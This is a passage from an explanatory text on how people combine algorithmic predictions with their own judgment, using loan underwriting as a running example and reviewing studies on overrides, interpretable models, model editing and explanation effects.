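| Nothing beyond the file | 0 | 34% | 29% |
| He has some savings at another bank | −4 | 30% | 27% |
| The hospital stay fully explains the missed payment | −20 | 14% | 19% |

She adjusts too much for the savings and too little for the hospital stay because averaging introduces two errors. It mixes in her weaker reading of the file, which lowers the estimate by 5 points even when she knows nothing new, and it halves the effect of the private fact. The two errors cancel when c = −10.

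The value of −20 comes from rerunning the model with a clean payment record, which gives this man 14%. A hospital stay can't reasonably make him safer than if he had paid on time, so −20 is the limit for her adjustment. If she thinks he might have missed the payment anyway, c is between −20 and 0.

None of the differences in the table changes the decision for this applicant, but they would for others. If the model's estimate is 29% and her own reading is 19%, averaging gives 24%, and she approves the loan without knowing anything the model doesn't. If the model's estimate is 50%, her reading is 40% and a private fact lowers the estimate by 28 points, the sound estimate is 22%. Averaging gives 31%, so she declines someone she should have approved.

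The sound estimate assumes that her reading of the file adds nothing to the model's. If her reading contains something useful that the model missed, or if her errors are partly independent of the model's, she should give her reading some weight. But that is no reason to give only half weight to a private fact that the model has never seen.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call the averaging habit naïve advice-weighting. A person with this habit gives the algorithm the same weight whether or not she has valuable private information, so she follows it too closely when her information is valuable and not closely enough when it isn't. In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. They tended towards constant weighting, which raised their prediction error by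 20% to 61%.

The researchers then tested two remedies. Showing people which variables the algorithm uses (feature transparency) reduced prediction error by 25%, even when the algorithm was a black box. In another experiment, encouraging people to depart from the algorithm's advice only on the basis of private information, rather than weigh the advice against their own prediction, reduced error by 34%.

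These were online prediction tasks, and an underwriter's private facts are messier. Still, the first remedy is easy to apply, because checking whether the model has a field for hospital stays doesn't require SHAP values or surrogate trees.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* suggests a way to build the second remedy into the software. It proposes asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't use, rather than asking them for a complete forecast. If the underwriter reads the same file as 24% on Monday and 32% on Friday, but judges the savings to be worth −4 points both times, her complete forecasts are 20% and 28%. Averaging them with the model's 34% gives 27% and 31%. Applying her adjustment to the model's 34% gives 30% on both days, because her inconsistent reading of the file doesn't enter the calculation.

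The paper proves that the advantage of asking for an adjustment grows with people's random error in using the shared data and shrinks with their random error in using private information. So it would help less if underwriters agreed on how to assess the files but differed widely on how much weight to give a hospital stay.

### Readable and opaque models at Tapestry

Knowing how a model works can also tempt people to override it even when they have no private information. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment on this at Tapestry, the large fashion company that owns Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman. Employees there called allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store.

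As Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, describes, allocators made half of the decisions with recommendations from a readable model and half with recommendations from an opaque one. According to Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Tapestry was replacing the readable model with the opaque one at the time. The models differed in several ways:

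| | Readable model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Weighted moving average | Recurrent neural network |
| Sales history | Last 3 weeks | Last 16 weeks |
| Other inputs | None | Promotions, holidays and others |
| Place in the company | The old system | The new system, which other allocators helped to develop and test |

An allocator could work out the readable model's recommendation by hand. Suppose a store sells 10, 20 and then 30 handbags in three weeks. If the latest week counts for 50%, the middle week for 30% and the earliest for 20%, the model recommends 23. One allocator might think sales are taking off and send 40, while another might think last week was a fluke and send 15. Both are reinterpreting three sales figures that the model has already used.

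Allocators accepted the opaque model's recommendations more often than the readable model's, and made better decisions with it. Brown reports that when the two models performed about equally well, overruling the readable one led to more frequent stockouts, fewer items sold and lower revenue.

To find out why, the researchers conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of them decision-makers. They concluded that allocators engaged in overconfident troubleshooting, which means rejecting a readable model's recommendation because they believed they understood complex processes better than they did. When a recommendation looked odd, allocators made up stories connecting the inputs to the output and used these stories to overrule the recommendation. They had no basis for such stories with the opaque model.

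The other part of DeStefano and colleagues' explanation is what they call "social proofing". Allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque model, and in an uncertain situation they took that as a reason to accept its advice.

The experiment can't separate the effect of readability from the effects of the other differences in the table. Comparing situations where the models performed equally well controls for accuracy, but allocators may have preferred the opaque model because it was new, because it used more data or because their colleagues had worked on it. The interviews suggest that readability mattered, but they consist of a few employees at one company explaining their own decisions.

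Some overrides of the readable model may also have been sensible. It used only three weeks of sales, so an allocator who knew about an upcoming holiday had information the model lacked. The opaque model already accounted for the holiday, so the same adjustment there would have counted it twice. Allocators who understood this would have overruled the readable model more often, and rightly. But such overrides should have raised sales, so they don't explain why the allocators did worse.

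### The same algorithm with different explanations

A cleaner test gives everyone the same recommendations and varies only what they see about the algorithm. Altintas and colleagues did this with 609 people recruited online, who managed a simulated bread shop. Each day they chose how many loaves to order without knowing demand or how much it varied. For 30 rounds, most made their own estimate, saw a recommendation and then picked one of the two, while a control group had no AI support.

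| What participants saw about the algorithm | Recommendations adopted |
|---|---|
| General information only (black box) | 45.2% |
| Why it makes its recommendations | 46.5% |
| How it computes them, step by step | 39.9% |
| Both why and how | 35.7% |
| Its total profit so far, next to their own | 48.2% |

People who saw both kinds of explanation adopted significantly fewer recommendations than those with a black box (p = 0.015). The step-by-step explanation alone had a smaller effect that was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.074). Participants could have earned about 10% more on average by always following the recommendations, and only 52 of the 609 earned more than the algorithm.

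Altintas and colleagues attribute the result to what they call computational overconfidence. Judging by participants' comments, people who saw how the algorithm worked felt they could simulate it and wrongly concluded that they could do better. This is close to the explanation from Tapestry. In this study, neither extra data nor respected colleagues could have caused the difference.

DeStefano and colleagues reported their result for conditions of high perceived uncertainty, but the bread shop results don't settle whether uncertainty matters. The step-by-step explanation lowered adoption by 10 points when demand was stable and 4 points when it varied widely. The combined explanation lowered adoption by 7 points when demand was stable and 12 points when it varied widely. Neither difference between stable and variable demand was statistically reliable. Overall, people followed the algorithm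 more when demand varied widely (48.3% against 37.5%), although they said they trusted it less.

People who saw the algorithm's profit trusted it more, but they weren't significantly more likely to adopt it than people given a black box. The researchers recruited this group four months after the others, so the comparison is weaker. Showing profit would also be difficult in lending, where profits take years to appear.

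Transparency helped people in the demand-prediction experiments and hurt them in the bread shop, probably in part because participants in the bread shop had no private information, so an explanation could only encourage them to redo the algorithm's work. The type of explanation also differed. A list of inputs draws attention to what the model is missing, while a step-by-step account draws attention to the calculation. If that is right, a lender should show its underwriters the list of inputs prominently and be more cautious about showing the calculation.

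In the apartment study, however, people who saw the model's coefficients stayed closer to its inflated price. In both studies, people who understood the model better were no better at choosing when to depart from it.

### How overrides turn out in practice

Four studies followed people who used algorithmic advice at work. None compared decisions with and without an explanation, so they are evidence about overrides in general.

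In bail decisions, a judge can override an algorithm's recommendation about a defendant. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

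As with refused loans, some outcomes are missing, because no one can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have misbehaved if released. The researchers developed new quasi-experimental methods to deal with this, and the 90% figure depends on those methods working. The figure is also a share of judges in one US city, not a share of overrides.

Angelova and colleagues offer suggestive evidence that the better judges were more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to highly salient events. An underwriter overreacts in this way when a vivid fraud case last week makes her suspicious of everybody in the same trade. The case is missing from the model, but it may have nothing to do with the current applicant.

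Child-welfare workers provide more encouraging evidence. At a hotline for reports of child maltreatment, workers use a tool that displays a risk score to help them decide which reports to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. A later paper by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, traces the errors to an implementation glitch.

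A glitch caused these errors, so they resemble the mistyped incomes in the earlier section on checking recommendations. A worker who has just heard the caller's allegations can check a misestimated score against them. The study doesn't show that she could also catch the mistakes a tool makes when it is working as intended. Those mistakes may occur in cases that are hard for everyone.

The hotline and bail studies also measure different things. The hotline study found that workers were more likely to overrule wrong scores than right ones, while the bail study found that the best judges beat the algorithm. People can do the first without doing the second when the algorithm is accurate. Suppose an underwriter overrules 30% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice from a model that is right 90% of the time. She has some ability to tell the two apart, yet her overrides lower accuracy from 90% to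 84%.

Experience doesn't reliably help people make better use of an algorithm's advice. In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, Allen and Choudhury studied IT support staff who resolved some problems manually and others with a tool that listed the most likely solutions. Only workers with moderate experience did significantly better with the tool. The least and most experienced workers both tended to ignore correct advice, apparently for different reasons. Novices lacked the ability to judge it, while veterans, who were best able to complement the tool, believed they understood the systems better and felt more accountable for anything that went wrong.

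Allen and Choudhury also note that experts can mistakenly believe they know something important that an algorithm has left out. A list of the model's inputs would at least let a veteran underwriter check whether the model already includes that information.

In the last study, people had almost no private information about the risk and still benefited from the AI. *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction* (Harris and Yellen, 2024) followed several hundred technicians who decide when to repair the engines of heavy-duty trucks. In March 2020 their company introduced a tool that alerts them when a truck is likely to break down. Every alert came with a very basic explanation, which names the type of failure, such as a coolant leak, and gives the severity label that the company's managers chose for that type.

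The tool used only sensor readings and fault codes that the technicians could already see. But a truck produces about 4,000 readings a day and a typical technician looks after 30 to 60 trucks, so nobody could read them all. The tool had no information about costs or what affects them, such as whether the workshop was already full, so technicians had to combine its alerts with what they knew about costs.

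Harris and Yellen estimate that technicians' predictions of breakdowns improved from 0.598 to 0.704, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The estimated savings were $240 to $480 per truck per year, or 85% of the most that better repair decisions could have saved. Managers had adopted the tool to help technicians identify high-risk trucks, but the savings came from fewer unnecessary repairs, because the absence of an alert helped technicians recognise when the risk was low.

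These figures depend on a statistical model of how technicians decide. The actual numbers of repairs and breakdowns didn't change significantly after the company introduced the tool. Harris and Yellen argue that rising repair costs hid the benefit, and they simulate what would have happened if costs had stayed constant.

As with the trucks, a lender may have another legitimate reason to depart from a recommendation. An underwriter may know no more than the model about an applicant's risk, but she may know that the loan is secured on a house and that a default would cost the lender very little. A 25% cut-off that treats every default as equally expensive would be wrong for that loan, even if the model's risk estimate is exactly right.

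### Legal duties

EU law covers both the power to override and the duty to explain. The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, and disregard or override their output. When a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects someone, Article 86 entitles them to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers credit scoring, so Article 14 will apply to lenders from then. Article 86 is in a different chapter and seems to have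 applied since 2 August 2026, but its practical effect is uncertain until the rules defining high-risk systems also apply. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right to information about automated decisions. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a counterfactual explanation, showing how different data would have changed the result, might be enough.

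## Using explanations to change processes, business rules and models

An override corrects one decision, but the next applicant with the same problem gets the same recommendation. For a lasting correction, a lender can change the process that the model describes, for example by letting borrowers choose a repayment date just after payday. It can also change the business rules around the model, such as the 25% cut-off, or the model itself, so that the same inputs produce a different estimate. Explanations can suggest all of these changes, but changing the process requires evidence about causes, which an explanation of a prediction doesn't provide.

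### Finding the bad machines in a chip factory

In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) used explanations to decide what to change in a Swiss factory where Hitachi ABB makes power semiconductors. One of the factory's transistor chips goes through 200 production steps, and the factory tests the chips only at the end. A low yield, meaning that few chips pass the test, therefore doesn't show which step caused the failures.

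The researchers had records of 1,197 batches, with 3,614 measurements such as gas flow and layer thickness. They chose the changes as follows:

1. Train a boosted-tree model to predict a batch's yield from its measurements.
2. Calculate the SHAP share of every measurement in every batch.
3. Average the sizes of each measurement's shares over all batches, and add up the averages for the measurements that belong to the same production step.
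4. Select the steps with the highest totals.
5. List possible changes to those steps with the factory's engineers, and pick the change with the best average share in past batches.

The total in point 3 is the importance of production step k:

Θₖ = Σⱼ (1/M) · Σᵢ |φᵢⱼ|

where φᵢⱼ is the share of measurement j in batch i, M is the number of batches, and the outer sum covers the measurements from step k. On a yield scale from 0 to 100, an implantation step scored 4.18 and an etching step 2.30, while 159 of the 200 steps scored less than 0.1. The company had agreed to test two changes, so the researchers selected these two steps.

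The engineers couldn't set the measurements directly, but they suspected that the readings depended on which machine did the work. Implantation could run on three machines, with average shares of +2.4, −11.4 and −13.4. Etching could run on four, two with averages below −12. The proposed change was to send wafers through the best machine at each step.

All the evidence so far was correlational, so the best machines might just have received the easier batches. Hitachi ABB therefore split a new batch of 24 wafers into four groups of six and treated them identically except at the two steps. The table gives the yield of each group.

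| | Worst etching machine | Best etching machine |
|---|---|---|
| Worst implantation machine | 38.2 | 85.7 |
| Best implantation machine | 50.6 | 86.0 |

The best pair of machines scored 47.8 points higher than the worst. The factory gained less than that, because its average batch had already scored 82.1. According to the company, the two changes reduced yield loss by 21.7% compared with that average. This figure is less reliable than the comparison within the trial, because it compares six wafers from one batch with a historical average.

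The trial also showed a weakness in the ranking. Implantation had the higher importance, but changing its machine added only 0.3 points when the wafers also went through the best etching machine. Changing the etching machine added at least 35 points whether or not the implantation machine was changed. Implantation ranked higher because the importance score averages over all past batches, and more of those had gone through bad implantation machines than through bad etching machines. A manager who wants to know the effect of a change therefore has to evaluate that change directly instead of relying on the step's rank.

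To explain the results, the factory's experts later suggested that the bad implantation machines were prone to particles that ruin chips, and that one type of etching machine scratched the wafers while loading them. The company then used the method on a different chip, and yield loss was 51.3% lower in the months after the change than in the months before, though other improvements may have contributed. Still, the company's usual tools and a linear regression that the researchers tried both missed the two steps involved.

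Senoner and colleagues point out that the method can't find a fault that never varies. If an oven always runs at the wrong temperature, the data contain no batches made at the right temperature to compare with. Similarly, if all of a lender's loans fall due on the first of the month, no explanation of its model could reveal that the date causes missed payments.

### When an influential input isn't a cause

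Suppose a bank calls some customers before a payment is due, and its model uses these calls as an input. Staff mostly call people who seem to be in trouble, perhaps because they mentioned a lost job in an email that the model never receives. Among 10,000 customers, the results are:

| | Staff called | Staff didn't call |
|---|---|---|
| In trouble | 160 of 800 defaulted (20%) | 60 of 200 defaulted (30%) |
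| Not in trouble | 4 of 200 defaulted (2%) | 264 of 8,800 defaulted (3%) |
| All customers | 164 of 1,000 defaulted (16.4%) | 324 of 9,000 defaulted (3.6%) |

Customers who received a call defaulted more than four times as often as the rest, so the model correctly predicts a much higher risk for them, and the explanation correctly shows that the call contributes heavily to that prediction. But within each group, a call reduced the risk of default by a third. If the bank concluded that calls cause defaults by annoying customers and stopped making them, defaults would rise from 488 to 570.

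The data doesn't contain the information that separates the two groups, so neither a better attribution method nor a more accurate model would solve this. The bank needs an experiment. It could take the next 2,000 customers whom staff would like to call, choose half of them at random, and call only those. It should then compare the two halves, including customers who didn't pick up, since those who answer may differ from those who don't. With 1,000 customers in each half, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 percentage points, so a real effect of 10 points would be clear, but with only 100 in each, chance could easily hide it.

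### Thresholds, referrals, exclusions and limits on overrides

Rules are cheaper to change than models, and a cut-off is the simplest one. It follows from what mistakes cost. If a good loan earns G and a default loses L, approving an applicant with risk r earns (1 − r)·G − r·L on average. This is zero when

r = G / (G + L)

This gives the lender's 25% cut-off when the lender loses three times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan, and a 50% cut-off for a secured loan on which it loses only as much as it earns on a good one. Underwriters who keep approving secured loans against the model's advice may therefore be correcting for a cut-off that is too low, and a separate cut-off for those loans would make these overrides unnecessary.

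Referral rules send certain cases to a person. Good cases to refer are those where the archive has few similar borrowers, fields in the file contradict each other, or the estimate is near the cut-off. A private fact worth 4 percentage points can change the decision when the estimate is 27%, but not when it is 60%. If 12% of 1,000 weekly applications have estimates between 20% and 30%, and each review takes half an hour, reviewing them all takes 60 hours a week.

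An exclusion means the model isn't used for some applicants. A lender might refuse anyone who went bankrupt in the past year, or handle small businesses by hand because its model was trained only on individuals. If the lender refuses a whole group, it can't tell from its own data whether the exclusion makes sense.

Limits on overrides are harder to set well. It is probably better to require an underwriter to name a fact that isn't among the model's inputs, and to get a supervisor's approval on large loans, than to cap how often she can overrule the model. A cap somewhere below 20% seems reasonable while the model is 90% accurate, because an underwriter who overrules more than 20% of its recommendations can't beat it. But if a credit agency sends faulty data for a week, most of the recommendations may be wrong, and a cap would force her to follow many of them.

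### Improving lending rules with an opaque model

A lender can also use an opaque model to find weak points in its rules. Gadzinski and Castello (2022), in *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions*, tried this on 4,445 short-term loans to new customers in the UK, 29% of whom defaulted. They started with a "fast-and-frugal tree", a short list of questions, each with at least one answer that settles the case. The first question was whether the applicant had spent more than five years in their current job. If so, the tree approved the loan. The other questions concerned earlier defaults, savings, home ownership and whether the applicant had a fixed job.

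Next, they trained ten neural networks on the same five inputs and drew partial dependence and ALE curves. Estimated risk fell by only a third between zero and five years in the job, which made the automatic approval after five years look risky. A fixed job barely lowered the estimated risk unless the applicant also had savings. The researchers used the curves to revise the tree by hand, moving the question about fixed jobs to the end. In a further version, they also refused applicants who had five to ten years in the job and a previous default, and required applicants with fixed jobs to have some savings.

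The last column of the table shows what a lender would earn from 1,000 applications, in units of the profit on one good loan, if each default cost three times that profit. This column is not from the paper.

| | Correct decisions | Good borrowers approved | Defaulters refused | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tree | 72.6% | 76.1% | 63.5% | 223 |
| Reordered tree | 76.6% | 92.4% | 36.4% | 103 |
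| Reordered tree with extra questions | 76.6% | 90.2% | 41.9% | 135 |
| Logistic regression, all 13 inputs | 79.1% | 91.5% | 47.0% | 189 |

(The paper's definitions of the two middle columns conflict, but only this reading reproduces its accuracy figures.)

The revised trees make more correct decisions because they approve many more applicants, and most applicants repay. They also approve far more applicants who default. When a default costs three times what a good loan earns, the least accurate strategy is the most profitable. The original tree is more profitable than the one with extra questions whenever a default costs more than about 1.6 times what a good loan earns.

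This doesn't show that the curves were misleading or that logistic regression is a poor choice. The algorithm that built the original tree weighed both kinds of mistake equally, and a stricter cut-off would let the regression refuse more defaulters. A lender should therefore decide how much each kind of mistake costs before it uses an explanation to improve its rules. Gadzinski and Castello note that approving someone who can't repay may matter more than refusing someone who can. The evidence for their method is also preliminary. The gain in accuracy over the original tree fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053), the data covered only loans that the lender had granted, and the paper reports no trial on new applicants.

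### Explaining the whole decision

Rules that act before or after a model can make an accurate explanation of the model useless. Suppose the lender's software estimates an applicant's risk at 14%, but a rule refuses him because he went bankrupt eight months ago and must wait a year. A SHAP explanation would correctly show how his low debt ratio and steady job affected the estimate, but not why he was refused. A counterfactual from the model alone would be no better, because even with lower debts he would be refused for another four months.

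Global explanations of the model also miss the effect of rules applied before it. If a rule decides every application with a recent bankruptcy before it reaches the model, shuffling the bankruptcy input doesn't change the model's output. The input's importance is therefore zero, even if the rule decides 3% of all applications. The lender's software should record which rule settled each case, and search for counterfactuals by running the complete sequence of rules and model. EU law seems to support this approach, since the Court of Justice's ruling on automated credit checks refers to the procedure actually applied to a person's data.

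### From logged overrides to a tested rule

When underwriters repeatedly override the model for the same reason, the lender may be able to turn that reason into a rule. This requires each underwriter to log the model's estimate, her decision and the fact behind it before anyone knows how the loan turned out.

Suppose that in one year, underwriters approved 300 applicants whom the model had recommended declining. They approved 90 of these because a hospital stay explained the applicant's only missed payment. The model's average predicted risk of default for these 90 was 31%, but only nine (10%) defaulted. An analyst proposes a rule to approve such applicants if a hospital letter covers the date of the missed payment.

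The 10% makes the rule look better than it is, because the underwriters chose whom to approve. They may have turned down other applicants with a letter because something else in the conversation worried them, and the rule would approve those people too. The lender then settles the wording of the rule and tests it on later files that weren't used to write it. Suppose it matches 40 of them. Underwriters approved 25, of whom three defaulted, and declined the other 15, so nobody knows whether those 15 would have repaid. The default rate for all 40 could be anywhere from 3/40, or 7.5%, to 18/40, or 45%. That range includes the break-even point of 25%, so the old files can't show whether the rule would lose money. The lender could find out by approving a random half of all matching applicants for a few months, perhaps with smaller loans, and waiting to see how many default.

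Using new files also protects against rules that pass by luck. An analyst who tries 40 worthless rules on the same data should expect about two to pass a test at the 5% level. A rule that passes can also become wrong later. If the lender adds hospital stays to the model's inputs, it has to drop the rule to avoid counting the same fact twice.

### Asthma and pneumonia

Sometimes the fault is in the model. In the best-known case, a mid-1990s project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one program produced the readable rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

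The project's doctors considered asthma a serious danger for these patients. But according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals had usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this treatment worked so well that patients with asthma died less often than others. This explanation rests on the doctors' judgment, because no one ran an experiment to test it.

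The model was therefore right about patients who received the usual care, but the hospitals needed to know what would happen if they sent a patient home. Checking the model's accuracy on other patients couldn't reveal this problem, because those patients had received the same care. Correcting the model may lower its measured accuracy, since the correction removes a pattern that helps predict who died.

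The project's neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The team knew how to remove the asthma pattern from the networks, for instance by retraining them without that input, but still chose logistic regression because the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women also received intensive treatment, a network could have learned that pregnancy makes pneumonia less dangerous.

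Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with ten pairs of interacting inputs on 14,199 pneumonia patients. It scored 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so they lost no accuracy by choosing a model doctors could read. In its charts, asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect the same cause for these two. An analyst can repair such a model by setting asthma's contribution to zero or making it positive. Deleting the asthma field and retraining seems less safe, because related inputs such as wheezing could pick up part of the pattern.

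A lender can create this problem with its own rules. Suppose its underwriters have only approved self-employed applicants who could show two years of audited accounts. These borrowers were unusually likely to repay, so the model learns that self-employment lowers risk. If the lender then trusts the model and stops asking for accounts, it will approve self-employed people who are much riskier than those in the training data.

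### Editing a model by hand

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program the researchers built for repairing additive models. The user selects part of a curve and flattens, smooths or redraws it. As the user edits, the program recalculates the model's accuracy for everyone, for the people the edit affects, and for groups such as women. It also saves each edit with a note so a colleague can review or undo it.

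Doctors and researchers used it to edit a model trained on the same pneumonia data. Besides removing the effect of asthma, they changed the curve for age. The model gave patients over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger, perhaps because the training data included so few of them. The team raised the predicted risk for these oldest patients to that of slightly younger ones. In a sample of 5,000 patients, the edit affected 28 and caused errors for two of them (7%), both survivors who the edited model predicted would die. The people affected were also disproportionately women, who live longer on average. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004, so checking it alone would not have revealed the error rate among the people affected or that most of the effect fell on women.

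These numbers measure the downside of an edit. The benefit would be that a very old patient gets a hospital bed because of it, but Wang and colleagues report no such outcomes. One data scientist in their study said that similar edits had made models more accurate in use, but this is one person's recollection.

Whether an edit is an improvement also depends on which mistakes matter more. In a model that predicts sepsis treatment in children, a doctor raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure even though many of those readings were probably errors. The doctor accepted more false alarms to miss fewer sick children. For prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm, the researchers would tend to accept more missed cases to avoid false alarms.

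The study's seven data scientists, four of whom worked in finance, disagreed about a similar choice in lending. They examined a model of loan repayment in which the chance of repaying rose as debt payments went from 0% to 3% of income, stayed level, and then fell between 8% and 40%. Five found the initial rise plausible, because people without debts may have little experience of managing loans. Two of the five still removed it. One wanted the curve to move in only one direction and thought that other inputs covered inexperience, while the other didn't want to punish people for having no debt. Another of the five kept the rise but smoothed out small bumps, and another wouldn't change it without asking finance experts. If a lender lets analysts edit its model alone, its credit policy may therefore depend on which analyst makes the edits.

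### Monotonic constraints

The edit that the data scientists liked best, along with deleting an effect, was to make a curve move in only one direction. Under such a monotonic constraint, estimated risk might never fall as debts rise. GAM Changer finds the smallest change that achieves this by minimising

Σ nₖ · (gₖ − sₖ)², with g₁ ≤ g₂ ≤ g₃ and so on

where sₖ is the model's score for band k of the input, gₖ is the new score, and nₖ is the number of people in the band. Suppose the lender has an additive model in which a debt ratio of 35–40% adds 0.7 to the log-odds of default, while a ratio of 40–45% adds only 0.5. The lower band contains 100 applicants and the higher one 300. The constraint gives both bands the weighted average, 0.55.

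The change is small, but it can alter decisions in both directions:

| Applicant's debt ratio | Total log-odds before and after | Risk before and after | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | −1.00, −1.15 | 26.9%, 24.0% | Changes to approve |
| 42% | −1.12, −1.07 | 24.6%, 25.5% | Changes to decline |

Before saving such an edit, the lender should list the applicants whose recommendations would change and check whether it can defend each kind of change.

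Software for boosted trees can often impose the same constraint during training, so a lender doesn't need an additive model to use one. Constraints are particularly useful when staff have to justify refusals. Two of the data scientists had to remove odd patterns because US lenders must give refused applicants reasons, and staff would find it hard to defend a reason like "your debts are too low" on the phone. But a constraint makes the model worse when the real relationship changes direction. Another participant gave the example of insurance claims, which are more common among young and old people than among middle-aged people.

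### Training on corrected explanations

An opaque model has no curve to redraw. An analyst can instead mark the inputs that it should ignore and add a penalty for using them:

training loss = prediction error + λ · Σ (influence of each marked input)²

The influence is usually the slope of the output with respect to that input. With λ at zero, training produces the original model. As λ grows, the model relies less on the marked inputs and loses whatever accuracy they provided.

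The penalty can fail without the explanation showing it. If a lender marks postcode for the penalty, the model may rely instead on the distance to the nearest branch, which carries much of the same information. The slope of the output with respect to a marked input can also be close to zero at every training case while the output still jumps between cases. To check the result, the analyst should change the marked inputs, run the model again and see whether the estimates change.

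### Patterns that nobody is looking for

People can penalise a bad pattern only after they notice it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help people notice such patterns in image models. The researchers deliberately trained faulty models. In one model's training data, every hand X-ray of a child before puberty carried a small hospital tag, so the model learned to estimate age from the tag. Other models relied on stripes or a blurred background. The researchers confirmed each fault by adding the tag, stripes or blur to clean images and checking that the model's answer changed at least 85% of the time.

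The researchers then tried heatmaps, a method that measures how much the model relies on a concept chosen by the user, and a method that finds the most influential training images. When the tag was in the image, heatmaps highlighted it, so a person who already suspected the tag could confirm it. The researchers could not detect the blur even when they knew about it. Heatmaps also gave false alarms, highlighting the tag for normal models that didn't use it.

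In another experiment, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The table gives the median ratings.

| | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 3 |
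| Concept method | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who weren't warned about possible faults, since their median rating for the faulty model never fell below the neutral 3. That is a demanding standard, and people with heatmaps or the concept method did rate the faulty model a point lower than the normal one, while people without explanations rated the two the same. The explanations seem to have made them somewhat uneasy, but not enough to reject the model. Only the concept method combined with a warning led people to reject it.

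*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common measure of how well any type of explanation detects an unknown spurious pattern and argues, more hopefully, that some may be effective.

A lender has an advantage because its model has a fixed list of named inputs, so a global explanation contains an entry for each one, as it did for asthma, whereas a tag in the corner of an X-ray has no entry until someone thinks of it. But tables can hide patterns too, especially in missing values. In the pneumonia data, a zero for one blood test meant that nobody had measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. The model treated the zero as a sign of low risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for patients who look healthy. A blank field in a loan application could work the same way. If underwriters skip the employer check for applicants they already trust, the model will learn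 to associate a missing check with low risk, and it will favour the next applicant whose check somebody forgot.

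## Whether explanations improve decisions on average

Heatmaps helped the radiologists and the Siemens inspectors, but Tapestry's allocators made worse decisions with a readable model than with an opaque one. These results depend on the task, the model and the people involved, so a lender can't use any of them to predict the effect of adding explanations to its screens. Several researchers have pooled the results of dozens of experiments. On average, people decide much better with AI advice than without it, but adding an explanation makes little difference to how often they are right.

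### Why an experiment needs three groups

Suppose the lender takes old applications whose outcomes it knows, and divides its underwriters at random into three groups:

| What the group sees | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| The application only | 70% |
| The application and the recommendation (AI-only support) | 78% |
| The application, the recommendation and an explanation | 79% |

The recommendation alone accounts for 8 of the 9 points the underwriters gained. Without the middle group, the lender would see only the total gain and might credit all of it to the explanations.

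To check for synergy, the lender also needs to know how often the model is right by itself.

Each underwriter should be in only one group. Someone who starts with explanations may learn how the model behaves and still use that knowledge once the explanations are removed, which would hide part of the explanations' effect.

### Standardised mean differences

Experiments measure performance on different tasks and scales, so researchers convert each result into a standardised mean difference before pooling them. The usual version is Hedges' g:

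g = J · (M₁ − M₂) / s

- M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the two groups;
- s is the standard deviation of people's scores within the groups;
- J = 1 − 3 / (4N − 9), where N is the total number of people, corrects a slight exaggeration in small samples.

If underwriters' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a gain of 1 point is a g of about 0.1. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

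The same gain in accuracy can produce different values of g. Suppose underwriters average 80% accuracy, their true abilities have a standard deviation of 5 points, and explanations add 2 points to everyone's accuracy. If each person decides only 20 cases, chance raises the standard deviation of their scores to about 10 points, so g is about 0.2. With 200 cases each, the standard deviation is about 6 points and g is about 0.35. A pooled g therefore has no exact equivalent in percentage points.

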